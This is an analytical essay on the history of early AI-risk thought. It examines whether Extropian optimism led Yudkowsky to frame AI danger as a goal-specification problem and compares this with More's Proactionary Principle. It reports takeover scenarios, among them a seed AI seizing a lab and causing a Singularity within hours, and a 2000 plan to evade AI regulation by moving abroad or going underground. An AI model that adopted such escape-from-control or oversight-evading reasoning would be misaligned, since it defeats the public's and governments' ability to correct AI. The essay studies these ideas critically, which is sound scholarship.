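# Proactionary techno-optimism and the framing of AI risk as a goal-specification problem

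## The people, the ideas and the claim to be tested

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. In the 1990s the Extropians, a mostly libertarian wing of the movement, argued about the far future on an email list. Several of the first people to work mainly on the dangers of advanced AI came from that list. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI. By 2001 he was describing the danger as a design problem, in which somebody would build a machine far cleverer than any human and would have to give it the right goals.

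Most Extropians thought technology was good on balance and distrusted attempts to restrict it. This outlook may have led Yudkowsky to describe the danger as he did, and his description may have drawn attention away from dangers from politics, competition between companies or states, or the use of AI by the powerful. This is a claim about causes, and at least two other explanations fit many of the same facts.

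### The Extropians and their lists

The philosopher Max More and Tom W. Bell started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. Bell coined the word "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. It refers to the intelligence, order and vitality of a living thing or an organisation, and its capacity to improve. More writes in the opening essay of More and Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013) that his Extropy Institute opened its email list in 1991 and held conferences from 1994. The magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, according to *The Extropian Creed*. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the list's better-known members include the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later directed Oxford's Future of Humanity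 Institute.

More recalls that "many and perhaps most" transhumanists of the late 1980s and 1990s had broadly libertarian politics. Yudkowsky (1999), announcing a new list of his own in *LIST: Singularitarians*, put "anarchocapitalistic ethics" among the Extropians' favourite topics; anarcho-capitalists want markets and private contracts to replace the state. The movement's written principles have a similar leaning. In the 2003 version, More defines "perpetual progress" partly as the "removal of political, cultural, biological, and psychological limits" to development. *The Politics of Transhumanism*, however, treats the combination of radical technological optimism and libertarianism as peculiar to the Extropians, and also describes liberal democratic and radical democratic wings of transhumanism.

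Yudkowsky, who joined the discussion as a teenager, thought that most people stop reasoning clearly about a future technology when it is too far beyond what they are used to. He graded ideas by "Shock Level", which he explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* was meant to measure what a person could take in stride. Somebody at level 2, for example, can contemplate galactic exploration "without turning a hair". The most shocking ideas were at level 4, so the list that Yudkowsky split off from the Extropians was called SL4. Its first email dates from 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* is a memoir by a participant who remembers a long argument there over whether an AI with general, human-like ability would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky thought it would be dangerous, and the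 participant came to agree, but others never did. The participant was writing two decades later and is unsure who belonged to which list. Still, if the people arguing shared an enthusiasm for technology, it did not lead them to agree about the danger of AI.

### A machine that improves itself

These people expected the Singularity, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which they thought would change the world beyond prediction. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised the idea in 1993. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design study of nearly book length, treats the Singularity as the only dividing line in history worth drawing, the end of some fifty thousand years in which human minds were the only intelligent ones.

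His route there was a seed AI, an AI designed to improve its own design and then use each improvement to make further ones. The nearest thing anyone had built was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It consisted largely of rules of thumb written as short pieces of code, and some of the rules altered other rules, including the ones that did the altering. Many of the altered rules crashed, and Eurisko discarded them. It had no general intelligence, and Yudkowsky counted it only as a first attempt. A program that understood its own code could choose its changes instead of finding them by trial and error, and each good change would make it better at finding the next.

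If that loop runs quickly enough, the result is a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human to far superhuman AI so fast that nobody outside the project, including governments, rivals and the public, can respond. *Creating Friendly AI* gives the time as "days or hours" in its glossary. Seven weeks later, in *Milestones for GISAI*, an email to SL4, Yudkowsky (2001) gave a definition that set no time limit. A hard takeoff has begun when the AI is climbing a curve of self-improvement that needs no significant further human help and will not level off until the AI has passed human intelligence by a wide margin. Such a takeoff shuts out the programmers too, so Yudkowsky told them that by the time it started they should have finished work on Friendly AI, his term for an AI whose goals are, and stay, good for humanity, or at least have installed a feature that halts the AI if its improvement suddenly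 accelerates.

### Giving a machine the wrong goal

A thermostat has a goal in the sense used here, although it has no desires. Yudkowsky's example turns on the heating at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74, which steers the house towards 73. A more capable machine would contain a model of the world as it is and a specification of the world as it should be, and would choose whatever action it predicted would lead from one to the other.

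Suppose someone asks such a machine to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved in 2001. More computers make success more likely, and computers are made of matter, so the machine converts the solar system into computers and kills everyone. Yudkowsky called this the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe and thought he had first heard it from Minsky. The machine has not malfunctioned, and neither it nor the person who wanted the proof meant any harm. The catastrophe happens because the goal left out nearly everything people care about, starting with their wish to stay alive. A human mathematician would have assumed these things without noticing.

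The goal-specification framing describes AI danger as a failure to give one powerful system the right goals. It places the remedy in the system's own design, whether programmers write out rules or build the system to learn what is good. Yudkowsky dismissed "endless lists of proscriptions" and wanted an AI that would learn what is good and correct its programmers' mistakes.

### The claim, in five steps

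The Riemann story would end the same way whoever owned the machine, whatever the law said about it, and whether or not a rival was racing to build another. According to the claim at issue, the beliefs of the people who told such stories explain why these things drop out. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Technology is good on balance.
2. Restricting it is therefore costly, and proposals to restrict it are suspect.
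3. People who believe this therefore set aside remedies that need law or politics.
4. They therefore describe the danger in terms that better design could fix.
5. Other dangers, from competition, from politics and from powerful users, therefore get less attention.

Support for the first two steps is easy to find in Extropian writing. More, the movement's founder, says that an optimistic flavour "necessarily permeates transhumanism", and that even the transhumanists most worried about extinction believe that "attempts to block advance will only increase risks". He was summarising other people's opinions in 2013, so this is weak evidence of what any one of them thought in 2001. More also insists that progress is not inevitable and that the same technologies could do great harm, so the optimism did not amount to a denial of danger.

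The chain's four steps are hard to establish because each opinion must have led to the next, and somebody could hold all five for unrelated reasons. The fourth step is the hardest, because it claims that people fitted their diagnosis to the remedies they were willing to use, when people usually diagnose first. Establishing the whole chain would still not settle whether Yudkowsky was right, since explaining why people held a view does not show it to be false.

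### Two rival explanations

Perhaps the technical argument alone explains why AI risk was framed as a problem of specifying goals, since a socialist who accepted its premises would reach the same conclusion. In the scenario Yudkowsky treats as the default, a single seed AI becomes superintelligent and quickly masters nanotechnology, meaning atomically precise manufacturing. The first such AI has, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Yudkowsky says he adopts this scenario partly as a cautious engineering assumption and partly because he thinks it the most likely one. He contrasts it with forecasters' usual assumption that AIs will operate within the world economy and the existing balance of power, and will need human cooperation. If an AI overturned that balance within days, laws, competitors and owners would have no time to constrain it, and the outcome would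 depend on its goals.

Yudkowsky gives a technical answer even to the political worry that nobody should hold so much power. He argues that humans abuse power because evolution left them with that tendency, and that a designed mind need not have it. On this explanation, the third and fourth steps of the chain happened in reverse order. The diagnosis came first, and law was set aside because it looked useless.

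However, people who have spent years expecting vast and sudden technological change may find a takeoff in days easier to believe than a civil servant would. If so, their outlook influenced the argument through its premises. That would support only part of the claim, because believing that technology will be fast and powerful is different from believing that restricting it is wrong.

The other rival explanation is more mundane. A few programmers with a small charity worked on what they could do, and people who mean to write a program themselves will naturally ask how to write it safely. In 1999 Yudkowsky passed on the complaint that nobody talking on the Extropians list had the resources to do anything. He judged his own circle "oversupplied with brains relative to money" and was ready to admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested. His new list was for publicity, business ideas,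 spare web space and software projects. He barred philosophy, ethics, and any question that did not reflect an immediate choice. The suggested topics did not include lobbying or legislation. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. By August 2001 he was setting milestones for the AI, such as forming the concept "three" from three billiard balls, and guessing which combination of milestones would let somebody teach it tic-tac-toe.

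But lack of money explains what people work on better than what they recommend. In April 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed that humanity give up some technologies altogether, a course known as relinquishment. He needed only a magazine article to do so, and a small charity could have endorsed the idea at no cost.

### Evidence that could separate them

The reasons people gave at the time are the most direct test of the three explanations. A programmer short of funds would say that regulation might help but was out of reach. Someone following the hard-takeoff argument would say that it could not work. Someone moved by the second step of the chain would say that it would do harm, and would probably say the same about regulating other technologies. The contents page of *Creating Friendly AI* puts a minus sign beside regulation and relinquishment and a plus sign beside selective support,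 which means speeding up the technologies one favours without stopping others. The minus sign marks regulation as a bad option rather than merely one out of reach, but does not show why. Page counts are little help, because all three explanations would lead one to expect the document's split of about 147 pages on design and 13 on policy. Stated reasons can be rationalisations, and those written to allies on a mailing list deserve somewhat more trust than those written for the public.

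The order of events also limits the claim. Extropian optimism was in print by 1990, early enough to be a cause. More's Proactionary Principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology, dates from 2004, which is too late. Joy's article preceded *Creating Friendly AI* by fourteen months, so restriction was already under discussion when Yudkowsky wrote. The *Timeline of AI safety* also lists older warnings. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin described the problem of aligning machines' goals with human ones in a 1979 book, and in 1966 Cecil Maxwell predicted that nations would hand their decisions to machines for fear of domination by nations that had already done so. Dangers from machines' goals and from competition were therefore both on record before there were any Extropians, and Extropian optimism cannot be the origin of the concern about goals. At most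 it explains why some Extropians took up that concern and neglected competition, and the claim has to be read in that narrower form.

Comparing people can tell us more, because these factors do not always occur together. Hanson shared the Extropian background but not the belief in a hard takeoff. People like him should have adopted the goal-specification framing anyway if optimism produces it, but worried about something else if belief in a hard takeoff does. We can also compare periods. The *Timeline of AI safety* describes the field as closely tied to transhumanism until 2012 and separate from it afterwards, with calls to pause AI development multiplying from 2023. If distrust of restriction was sustaining the framing, people who lose that distrust should become less committed to the framing.

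In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology as well as AI, but chiefly as a weapon. He thought accidental runaway replication was "fairly easy to prevent" and worried more about military use, given the human habit of making explosive things and using them on each other. He therefore placed the danger of nanotechnology in the people who would use it, and the danger of AI in the machine. The hard takeoff can explain this difference, which his general optimism about technology cannot. Yet he concluded that AI had better arrive before nanotechnology, and he did not suggest in that passage that anyone should be stopped from building either, which is what the second step of the chain would lead us to expect.

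## The Proactionary Principle and the case against precaution

In 2004, Max More wrote the Proactionary Principle, the fullest expression of the Extropian distrust of restriction. He meant it to replace the precautionary principle, the rule that a suspected serious harm can justify restricting a technology before anyone has proved the harm. The precautionary principle began in Germany as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and since the 1980s governments have written it into many environmental agreements. More's principle has had no such success. Holbrook and Briggle (2013) noted in *Knowing and acting* that no official policy cited it and that few academics outside transhumanism had discussed it.

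### Weak and strong precaution

Governments and campaigners have worded the precautionary principle in different ways. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures, but only where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". In *The Proactionary Principle*, More treats this as the weaker form. The stronger form applies to any threat of harm. His example is the Wingspread Declaration, whose signatories wanted precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. They also placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. He also describes a still stricter version, without naming anyone who held it, under which nobody may introduce a technology until science has proved that no harm will result.

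Suppose a pesticide might cause mild rashes. Under the Wingspread wording, that suspicion is enough to restrict it, and the manufacturer has to prove it safe. Under the Rio wording, the harm is probably too slight to count, and a ban that cost farmers a lot might not be cost-effective anyway.

More rejects both forms. He argues that people who apply the principle imagine the worst a technology could do and assume that doing without it is harmless. They spend money on hypothetical dangers instead of on infection and hunger, and they forget that regulation can damage health too, for instance by making a country poorer. They make innovators prove safety in advance, whereas common law holds people liable for injuries they cause. More thinks that consistent precaution would have left humanity without chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

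These objections work best against the strong form of the precautionary principle. Holbrook and Briggle complain that More can present the two principles as opposites only by "casting the precautionary principle in extreme terms". The European Commission's 2000 guidance already requires officials to keep precautions proportionate, compare costs with benefits and follow new research, and More accepts some restrictions on activities that could well do severe harm. Holbrook and Briggle therefore place both principles on a single scale of how much people should know before they act, and they think a regulator could reach much the same decision from either. That is plausible for a pesticide, which scientists can test, but the burden of proof matters far more for an AI that nobody has built.

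### Ten rules from a debate about medicine

The new principle came out of the Vital Progress Summit, an online debate that Extropy Institute (2004) scheduled for 15 to 29 February 2004. The summit targeted *Beyond Therapy*, a report by President George W. Bush's bioethics council that questioned the use of medicine to enhance healthy people. In *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004), the institute promised a "ProActionary Statement" against the report and the precautionary principle. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had written about AI, was a keynote speaker, and Marvin Minsky lent his support, but the debate was about biotechnology and ageing. By May, Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) was presenting More's text as an answer to opponents of stem cell therapies and longer lives.

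Version 1.0 had seven parts. Version 1.2, published as *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) on 29 July, listed ten parts, although the text gave the number as nine. In November, More (2005) merged two overlapping rules about priorities, added one about trade-offs, and asked the Extropian email list for comments on the resulting ten-part version of *The Proactionary Principle*. He also widened the principle between 2004 and 2005. The original duties applied "when restrictive measures are proposed", but the later ones also apply to people deciding whether to develop or deploy a technology.

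Throughout these revisions, More kept the rule that "the burden of proof therefore belongs to those who propose restrictive measures", which reverses the Wingspread wording. Under his principle, anyone considering a restriction must also estimate what people would lose by abandoning the technology, including the costs and risks of whatever they would use instead. Restrictions deserve consideration only if the possible harm is both significantly likely and significantly severe, and they must be proportionate to the probable effects. If the activity also has benefits, regulators should discount the harm according to how well people could adapt to it.

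More's order of priorities puts threats to humans and other intelligent beings ahead of threats to other species, and human health ahead of the environment. It also puts immediate threats before distant ones, known and proven threats before hypothetical ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible harms before temporary ones.

### The cost of a late drug

Drug approval is the standard example of a lost opportunity. Delaying a good drug causes deaths, as approving a harmful one does, but journalists can find the harmful drug's victims, while nobody can tell which patients the delayed drug would have saved. More (2006), in the published version of a July 2005 lecture, argued that regulators therefore tend to exaggerate dangers and discount benefits, even unintentionally.

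Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, explained his early hostility to regulation with the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He reported that the agency's slow approval process prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping harmful drugs off the market, but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones.

The figures match those in Gieringer's *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), except that Gieringer gave them per decade. Yudkowsky's totals are therefore about ten times too high, but this doesn't affect the ratio between them.

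Gieringer, a policy consultant at Stanford, estimated how much of the fall in American death rates between 1950 and 1977 new drugs had caused. He concluded that delaying all new drugs by one year would cause 37,000 to 76,000 deaths per decade, or 32,000 to 65,000 excluding tuberculosis. Approval of important drugs then took 8 to 19 months, and scaling the figures to those delays gave him 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade. To estimate the benefit of strict regulation, he compared drug accidents in the United States with those in other developed countries, where regulation had been looser. By his estimate, the stricter American rules prevented about 5,000 casualties per decade, or at most 10,000.

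Gieringer called his mortality estimates "best guess" figures. He warned that he might have overstated the harm from delay by assuming that every delay in approval postpones all later benefits equally. On the other hand, he counted only deaths as harm from delay, but counted both deaths and disabling injuries when estimating the benefits of regulation. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the calculation omits worthless medicines that nobody tries to sell because they would fail the approval process. That is a good objection to abolishing approval, but Gieringer was comparing stricter with looser regulation.

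Later evidence also supports this view. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, studied laws that had sped up American drug approval. They estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most about 56,000. Yudkowsky therefore had a reasonable case that regulators had been too slow with medicines.

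### When the possible loss is extinction

The same arithmetic can favour delay when a technology might kill everyone. About 6.5 billion people were alive in 2005. At 120,000 deaths per year of delay, the top of Yudkowsky's range, a one-year delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 54,000. With Gieringer's corrected maximum of 12,000 deaths a year, a reduction of about 1 in 540,000 would be enough. Counting the future generations who would never be born lowers the threshold further.

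A good record with past technologies helps little in estimating the probability that a new one will cause human extinction, because nobody would be alive to make the estimate if an earlier one had.

An optimist can reply that superintelligent AI would do much more good than a new drug. Roughly 55 million people died each year in the mid-2000s. If a friendly superintelligence could have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay would have had to cut the probability of extinction by about 0.85 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation as it lost. Delay could also increase the danger if something worse arrived in the meantime, as Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology would. Whether the possibility of extinction justifies restriction therefore depends on the size of the risk and how much a delay would reduce it.

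Extinction also removes the chance to learn from mistakes. More's principle relies on "learning by acting" and on compensating for harm afterwards. The sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide, but the FDA had not yet approved it when the news broke in Europe. Gieringer doubts that more laboratory work would have revealed the danger, because 13 of 22 later animal experiments did not show it. He concludes that if other countries had been as cautious as the United States, Americans might have suffered the disaster. Learning by acting worked in this case, but only after children in other countries were harmed, and only because people survived to learn from it.

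Gieringer himself proposed letting people buy unapproved drugs with suitable warnings, so patients who preferred to wait could do so, but nobody could opt out of a hard takeoff.

The sociologist Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska defend proactionary risk-taking in their book *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). In an article the Breakthrough Institute reprinted as *The Proactionary Principle*, Fuller argues that restrictions endanger humanity by preventing the kind of radical experiments that have led to leaps in knowledge. He also distrusts long-range forecasts of catastrophe, and jokes that a model predicting the end of the world in 50 years will be gone in 25. But a better model might show a greater danger, and forecasts of a technology's benefits are just as likely to become outdated.

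Holbrook and Briggle describe Fuller's plan for a welfare state that would reward people for taking risks and protect them from the consequences. He wants the state in charge partly because he distrusts corporations that put profit first. A government could compensate the subjects of a failed medical experiment, but not an extinct species. Still, Fuller welcomes technological risk and wants a strong state to manage it, so the third step of the causal chain, from distrust of restriction to setting politics aside, does not follow from enthusiasm for risk alone.

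### Superintelligent AI under More's rules

In 2005 nobody had built a superintelligent AI or knew how to. Applying More's November version to one gives a mixed result:

| More's rule | Application to superintelligent AI in 2005 | Effect on the case for limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Guard the freedom to innovate | Those who want limits must prove the danger without a machine to test | Weakens it |
| 2. Use objective methods | Forecasters must explain their methods and consult disinterested experts | Unclear |
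| 3. Be comprehensive | The sum includes cures forgone, but also the wider effects of a takeoff | Could go either way |
| 4. Be open | Everyone alive is an affected party and should be able to contribute | Strengthens the case against secret projects |
| 5. Simplify | The decision process should be no more complex than necessary | None |
| 6. Prioritise | The danger is distant and hypothetical, but irreversible | Could go either way |
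| 7. Keep measures in proportion | The harm would be extreme and nobody could adapt to it, but its probability is disputed | Depends on the probability |
| 8. Respect trade-offs | People cannot each choose how much of the risk to take | Strengthens it somewhat |
| 9. Treat risks symmetrically | Extinction by AI counts the same as extinction by an asteroid | None |
| 10. Revisit the decision | A hard takeoff might leave no time to reconsider | Strengthens the case for deciding early |

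The most important conflict is within rule 6, and More does not explain how to resolve it. If his clauses form a strict order, AI danger ranks below any immediate threat to human life before anyone considers that extinction is irreversible. If decision-makers weigh the clauses together, it could rank near the top. With 6.5 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 65 million expected deaths, more than die from all causes in a year.

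Max More recommends the measure with the highest expected value, but he wants people to find it "by giving priority to more certain over less certain threats". An expected value already accounts for uncertainty, because it multiplies each loss by its probability. Giving extra priority to more certain threats counts the uncertainty twice, and this most underweights small chances of enormous losses.

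A government that followed the rules literally in 2005 would therefore probably have put no limits on AI research and spent its money on malaria first. That is closer to ignoring AI danger than to treating it as a goal-specification problem. However, the rules do not forbid private study of hypothetical dangers, so Yudkowsky's small charity could have carried on as before. They also do not imply anything about where the danger lies, so someone could accept all ten and believe that AI was dangerous because of its goals, its owners or a race between states.

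Yudkowsky's programme goes against More's principle in one respect. He wanted the work on Friendly AI finished before the takeoff, because there might be no second attempt. This is precaution in the ordinary sense, although the people building the machine would impose it on themselves.

In the July 2005 lecture, More acknowledged that nanotechnology carried risks up to "huge world-eating problems", and he worried about self-replication, weapons and terrorists. He thought regulation would do little about military and terrorist uses, since no terrorist would submit a device to the FDA for approval. He also feared that a global regulator would impose the most restrictive country's policy on everyone. He suggested industry standards, self-regulation, published scorecards and pressure from ethical investors. Although More distrusted regulation, he still located much of the danger in the people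 who would use the technology and did not treat misuse as a design problem. His example therefore counts against the fourth step of the chain.

### The attitude before the principle

*Creating Friendly AI* appeared three years before the Proactionary Principle, so only the older attitude behind the principle could have influenced the paper. This order fits Holbrook and Briggle's suspicion that such principles often serve as "masks" for values people already hold. On this view, a libertarian adopts the proactionary principle because it suits his politics, and may turn precautionary if someone drills for gas near his house.

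More had expressed this attitude in writing for years. *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) says the movement's principles first took shape in the late 1980s. Version 2.6, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), attacks "apocalyptic environmentalism" and argues that market prices prevent "any need for a brake on growth and progress". In it, More also promises to resist people who use the state to impose their judgments of safety, but that passage is about self-experimentation, in which the person who takes the risk also bears most of the harm. The same text favours "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies". It contains neither the burden-of-proof rule nor the ranking of threats.

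The 1998 version of *The Extropian Principles* was milder. More replaced the principle of "Spontaneous Order", which had praised the free market, with one called "Open Society". In 1996 he had been sceptical of "political solutions", but now he was sceptical only of "coercive political solutions" (More, 1998). He also opposed "dangerous concentrations of coercive power". An Extropian who took that seriously had a reason to worry about who would control a superintelligent machine, so any neglect of the question by Extropians can't be blamed on their published principles.

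Yudkowsky traces his own attitude further back, to his father and to *A Step Farther Out*, which he read at nine. In that book, the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered predictions of famine and exhausted resources. It was also on More's reading list, but Yudkowsky does not mention the Extropians as an influence here. He remembers being "allergized" to anyone who pointed out that technology has risks as well as benefits, because he suspected such people of wanting to regulate it "into oblivion". This is direct testimony for the second step of the chain, although he gave it in 2008, when he was looking back critically on his youth.

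The essay, which Read the Sequences reprints, also describes what happened when he first saw that a technology might end humanity. In 1997 or 1998 he was arguing with other enthusiasts who thought nanotechnology would be easy to defend against. He pointed out that even diamond walls would not stop a nuclear weapon, and by the end of the debate he had realised that human survival was at stake. He did not reconsider his other conclusions. His optimism had already led him to plan to build AI as fast as possible, and he now decided that it had to arrive before nanotechnology.

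## From speeding up the Singularity to Friendly AI, 1996 to 2003

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky announced a plan to bring about the Singularity. His email, *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), set a target date of 2010, and his signature included the words "Voting for Libertarians". According to essays he wrote in 2008, he had decided by the end of 2002 that his early AI designs would have been disastrous and that he was not ready to write an AI. Those essays present his younger self as a warning, so he may have made the story neater than it was, and his posts from the time are better evidence where they exist.

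### The Plan to Singularity

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed building a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky guessed that, at the rate of progress at the time, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010 and AI in about 2020, and he wanted to bring AI forward by ten years.

He thought no single team could write a mind, so volunteers and companies would have to do most of the work. Programmers would first build an open-source AI framework, whose code anybody could read and improve, and use it to find bugs and make software cheaper to write. By his figures, information technology accounted for half of American capital spending, which gave companies a strong motive to adopt the framework and pay for better versions. Once an industry had grown up around the framework, a non-profit called the Singularity Institute would fund the last stage, a seed AI running on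 rented supercomputers. He thought roughly $100,000 would be enough to get started.

Yudkowsky expected opposition. He said his supporters should resist attempts to regulate AI and be ready to "evade those regulations if they are successful". They would keep copies of their work offshore so that they could move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. If a government banned AI altogether, they might have to go underground and submit their code anonymously, under encryption. He thought a complete and enforceable ban was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue, and he saw a slight chance that legislators would hold back if they knew the project would just move abroad.

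The plan also addressed one social danger, mass unemployment. Yudkowsky wanted developers to be selective about which uses of AI they supported, speeding up those that would help people adapt, such as education, and avoiding those that would raise productivity faster than the economy could absorb.

But he based the deadline on the danger of war. He foresaw powerful organisations developing military nanotechnology as fast as they could, trying to keep it from everyone else, and then using it for blackmail or attack. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make war less likely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. He expected such weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened. He therefore did not think people could "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". He also wanted designs ready for space stations where part of humanity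 might survive if nanotechnology came first.

This counts against the fifth step of the causal chain, that people like Yudkowsky gave less attention to dangers from competition. He built his timetable around this danger. The third step, from distrust of restriction to setting politics aside, is better supported. His answer to an arms race was "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe", and one of his rules for influencing the future was "Don't meddle", by which he meant that nobody should get sidetracked into sociology or politics.

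In *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he explained why he was racing nanotechnology instead of trying to slow it down. He began by admitting that the Singularitarians, his name for people working to bring the Singularity about, had grown out of "transhumanist anarchocapitalism" and strongly opposed attempts to suppress any technology. But "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument", he wrote, and he offered several arguments. If the democracies banned nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it. A Congress that had regulated nanotechnology would move on to AI. Enthusiasts who sabotaged each other's favourite technologies would leave the future to less far-sighted people. And he could not be sure that the hardware AI would need could be built without nanotechnology research.

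These arguments are about nanotechnology, so none of them depends on a hard takeoff. They are therefore good evidence that Yudkowsky's distrust of restriction was a separate belief, which he held before he worried about an AI's goals, and that he knew where it came from. He still supported some uses of state power, and was "fully in favor" of stopping dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed, as with nuclear weapons. Plenty of people with no libertarian sympathies would also accept the point about rogue states.

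### A superintelligence that needs no instructions

The seed AI in the plan would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". Leaving that decision to the AI looks reckless unless one accepts Yudkowsky's argument from two years earlier that a superintelligence would find the right morality by itself.

*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) treated questions of morality as questions of truth. An AI might start with goals imposed by its programmers, but it would keep redesigning itself, and its goals would have to survive each redesign. A goal with good reasons behind it would survive because the AI could find those reasons again, whereas the AI would have no reason to restore an arbitrary goal once it had dropped it. Yudkowsky pointed out that intelligent humans already replace the goals that evolution gave them with goals of their own. He put the chance at 85 per cent that,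 beyond some level of intelligence, reasoned goals were certain to prevail over arbitrary ones, at least in any seed AI that humans could design.

Programmers therefore did not need to supply a morality, and Yudkowsky told them not to try. He called the idea of a superintelligence that kept goals programmed by humans "totally improbable and incredibly dangerous".

There might be no true morality to find. He gave this a "moderate probability" but said that it "cancels out" when one decides where to put one's effort. Suppose the probability that a real good exists is *p*. If there is none, then on his assumption nothing matters and every outcome is worth zero. The expected value of any action is then

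*p* × (its value if a real good exists) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

The second term is always zero, so the same action comes out best whether *p* is 90 per cent or 1 per cent.

He had once said that superintelligences would be ethical, but by 1998 he admitted that he had not known what "ethical" meant, and that the ultimate good "could mean rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms". He reduced the matter to three questions: whether superintelligences would need atoms, whether they would consider humans valuable, and whether they would upgrade humans by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, he wrote, "we're dead". He thought there were excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions.

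This prospect did not put him off. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he wrote that humanity's role was "to become or create our successors". In the *Principles* he even said that people might still share the goal of a Singularity that was sure to exterminate them, since dying while creating something better was less pointless than dying of old age. Yudkowsky had written about AI killing everyone before he wrote about Friendly AI, but he did not yet regard it as a design fault, because he assumed that the machine would know best.

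A gap in the argument is that a machine can know a truth without acting on it. The machine in the Riemann Hypothesis story could discover every moral truth and still turn the solar system into computers, because its goal is to find a proof. It would judge any proposed new goal by whether adopting it would help with the proof.

Yudkowsky already believed in something close to a hard takeoff. Max More had doubted that human-level AI would lead immediately to drastically superhuman AI. *Singularity Analysis* replies that a more intelligent AI can write more efficient code for itself, which makes it more intelligent on the same hardware. The AI keeps improving if each gain leads to another at least as large, and stalls if the gains shrink. Yudkowsky expected the AI to stall somewhere short of human intelligence and then shoot past it, although he repeatedly conceded that More could be right.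 If it did stall at the human level, he expected it to stay there for ten years at most.

By October 1999, Yudkowsky was imagining an AI going from first rewriting itself to the Singularity within hours. His email *>H: The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out a "hoped-for timeline". At 9 am on 8 January 2008, a seed AI begins rewriting itself on the world's spare computers. At 10 am it takes over a small nanotechnology lab in the Singularity Institute's basement, and at 2 pm the Singularity occurs across the planet. The institute has told the press that it is testing an AI, in a jargon-filled release that avoids the word "Singularity". "No fuss. No mess. No time to panic," he wrote. That August, when somebody warned that reaching the Singularity meant "crossing a sea of turmoil", he had answered that it would be "over before anyone has time to panic". He presented this speed as an advantage,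 although it would prevent anyone outside the project from correcting a mistake.

In 1999, Yudkowsky was optimistic about technology, opposed restricting it, and was convinced that a takeoff could finish in an afternoon, but he did not think that programmers had to get the machine's goals right. Neither optimism nor belief in a hard takeoff was therefore enough to produce the goal-specification framing. He still lacked the idea that a superintelligence could be wrong about what to do.

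### A new danger and the same plan

Yudkowsky wanted to speed up the Singularity before he had nanotechnology as a reason. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading that the world would "pass beyond our understanding". He immediately agreed and decided to devote his life to the Singularity. Within months he had written an essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. His November 1996 email announcement, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), promised readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life: 'Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!'" The email does not mention nanotechnology or any other danger.

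During an argument in 1997 or 1998, he realised that nanotechnology could end humanity. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalls asking himself how he had missed something so obvious and concluding that he must have been too attached to the benefits he expected from the technology. He fitted the new danger into his existing view with "a minimum of propagated changes", rather than checking his other opinions, above all his opinion of AI, for the same bias. Events had challenged his old plans, he writes, "but my mind found reasons to keep them".

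Documents from the time support this account of the order. In 1996 he wanted speed for the sake of the Singularity, and in 2000 he wanted it to beat nanotechnology. He gave further reasons in the *Principles*. By his count, 150,000 people died every day, and delay would condemn many more to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted to keep them alive. He also argued that somebody would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that only a superintelligence could have a conscience.

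When someone keeps a conclusion while their reasons for it change, it is natural to suspect that the conclusion rests on something else. The new reasons could still be good. Someone who had never met an Extropian might see a nanotechnology arms race coming and want a wiser mind in charge before it finished. But that person would presumably ask whether the wiser mind might be just as dangerous. Yudkowsky could have asked this in 1998, when he wrote that a superintelligence might use humans for atoms. By his own later account, he believed until after 2000 that the Singularity would be too intelligent to go wrong.

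This is the clearest sign in the story that optimism distorted his judgement. His optimism let him assume that the machine's goals would turn out right on their own, which delayed the goal-specification framing. The causal chain does not predict this delay.

### Friendly AI and the Singularity Institute

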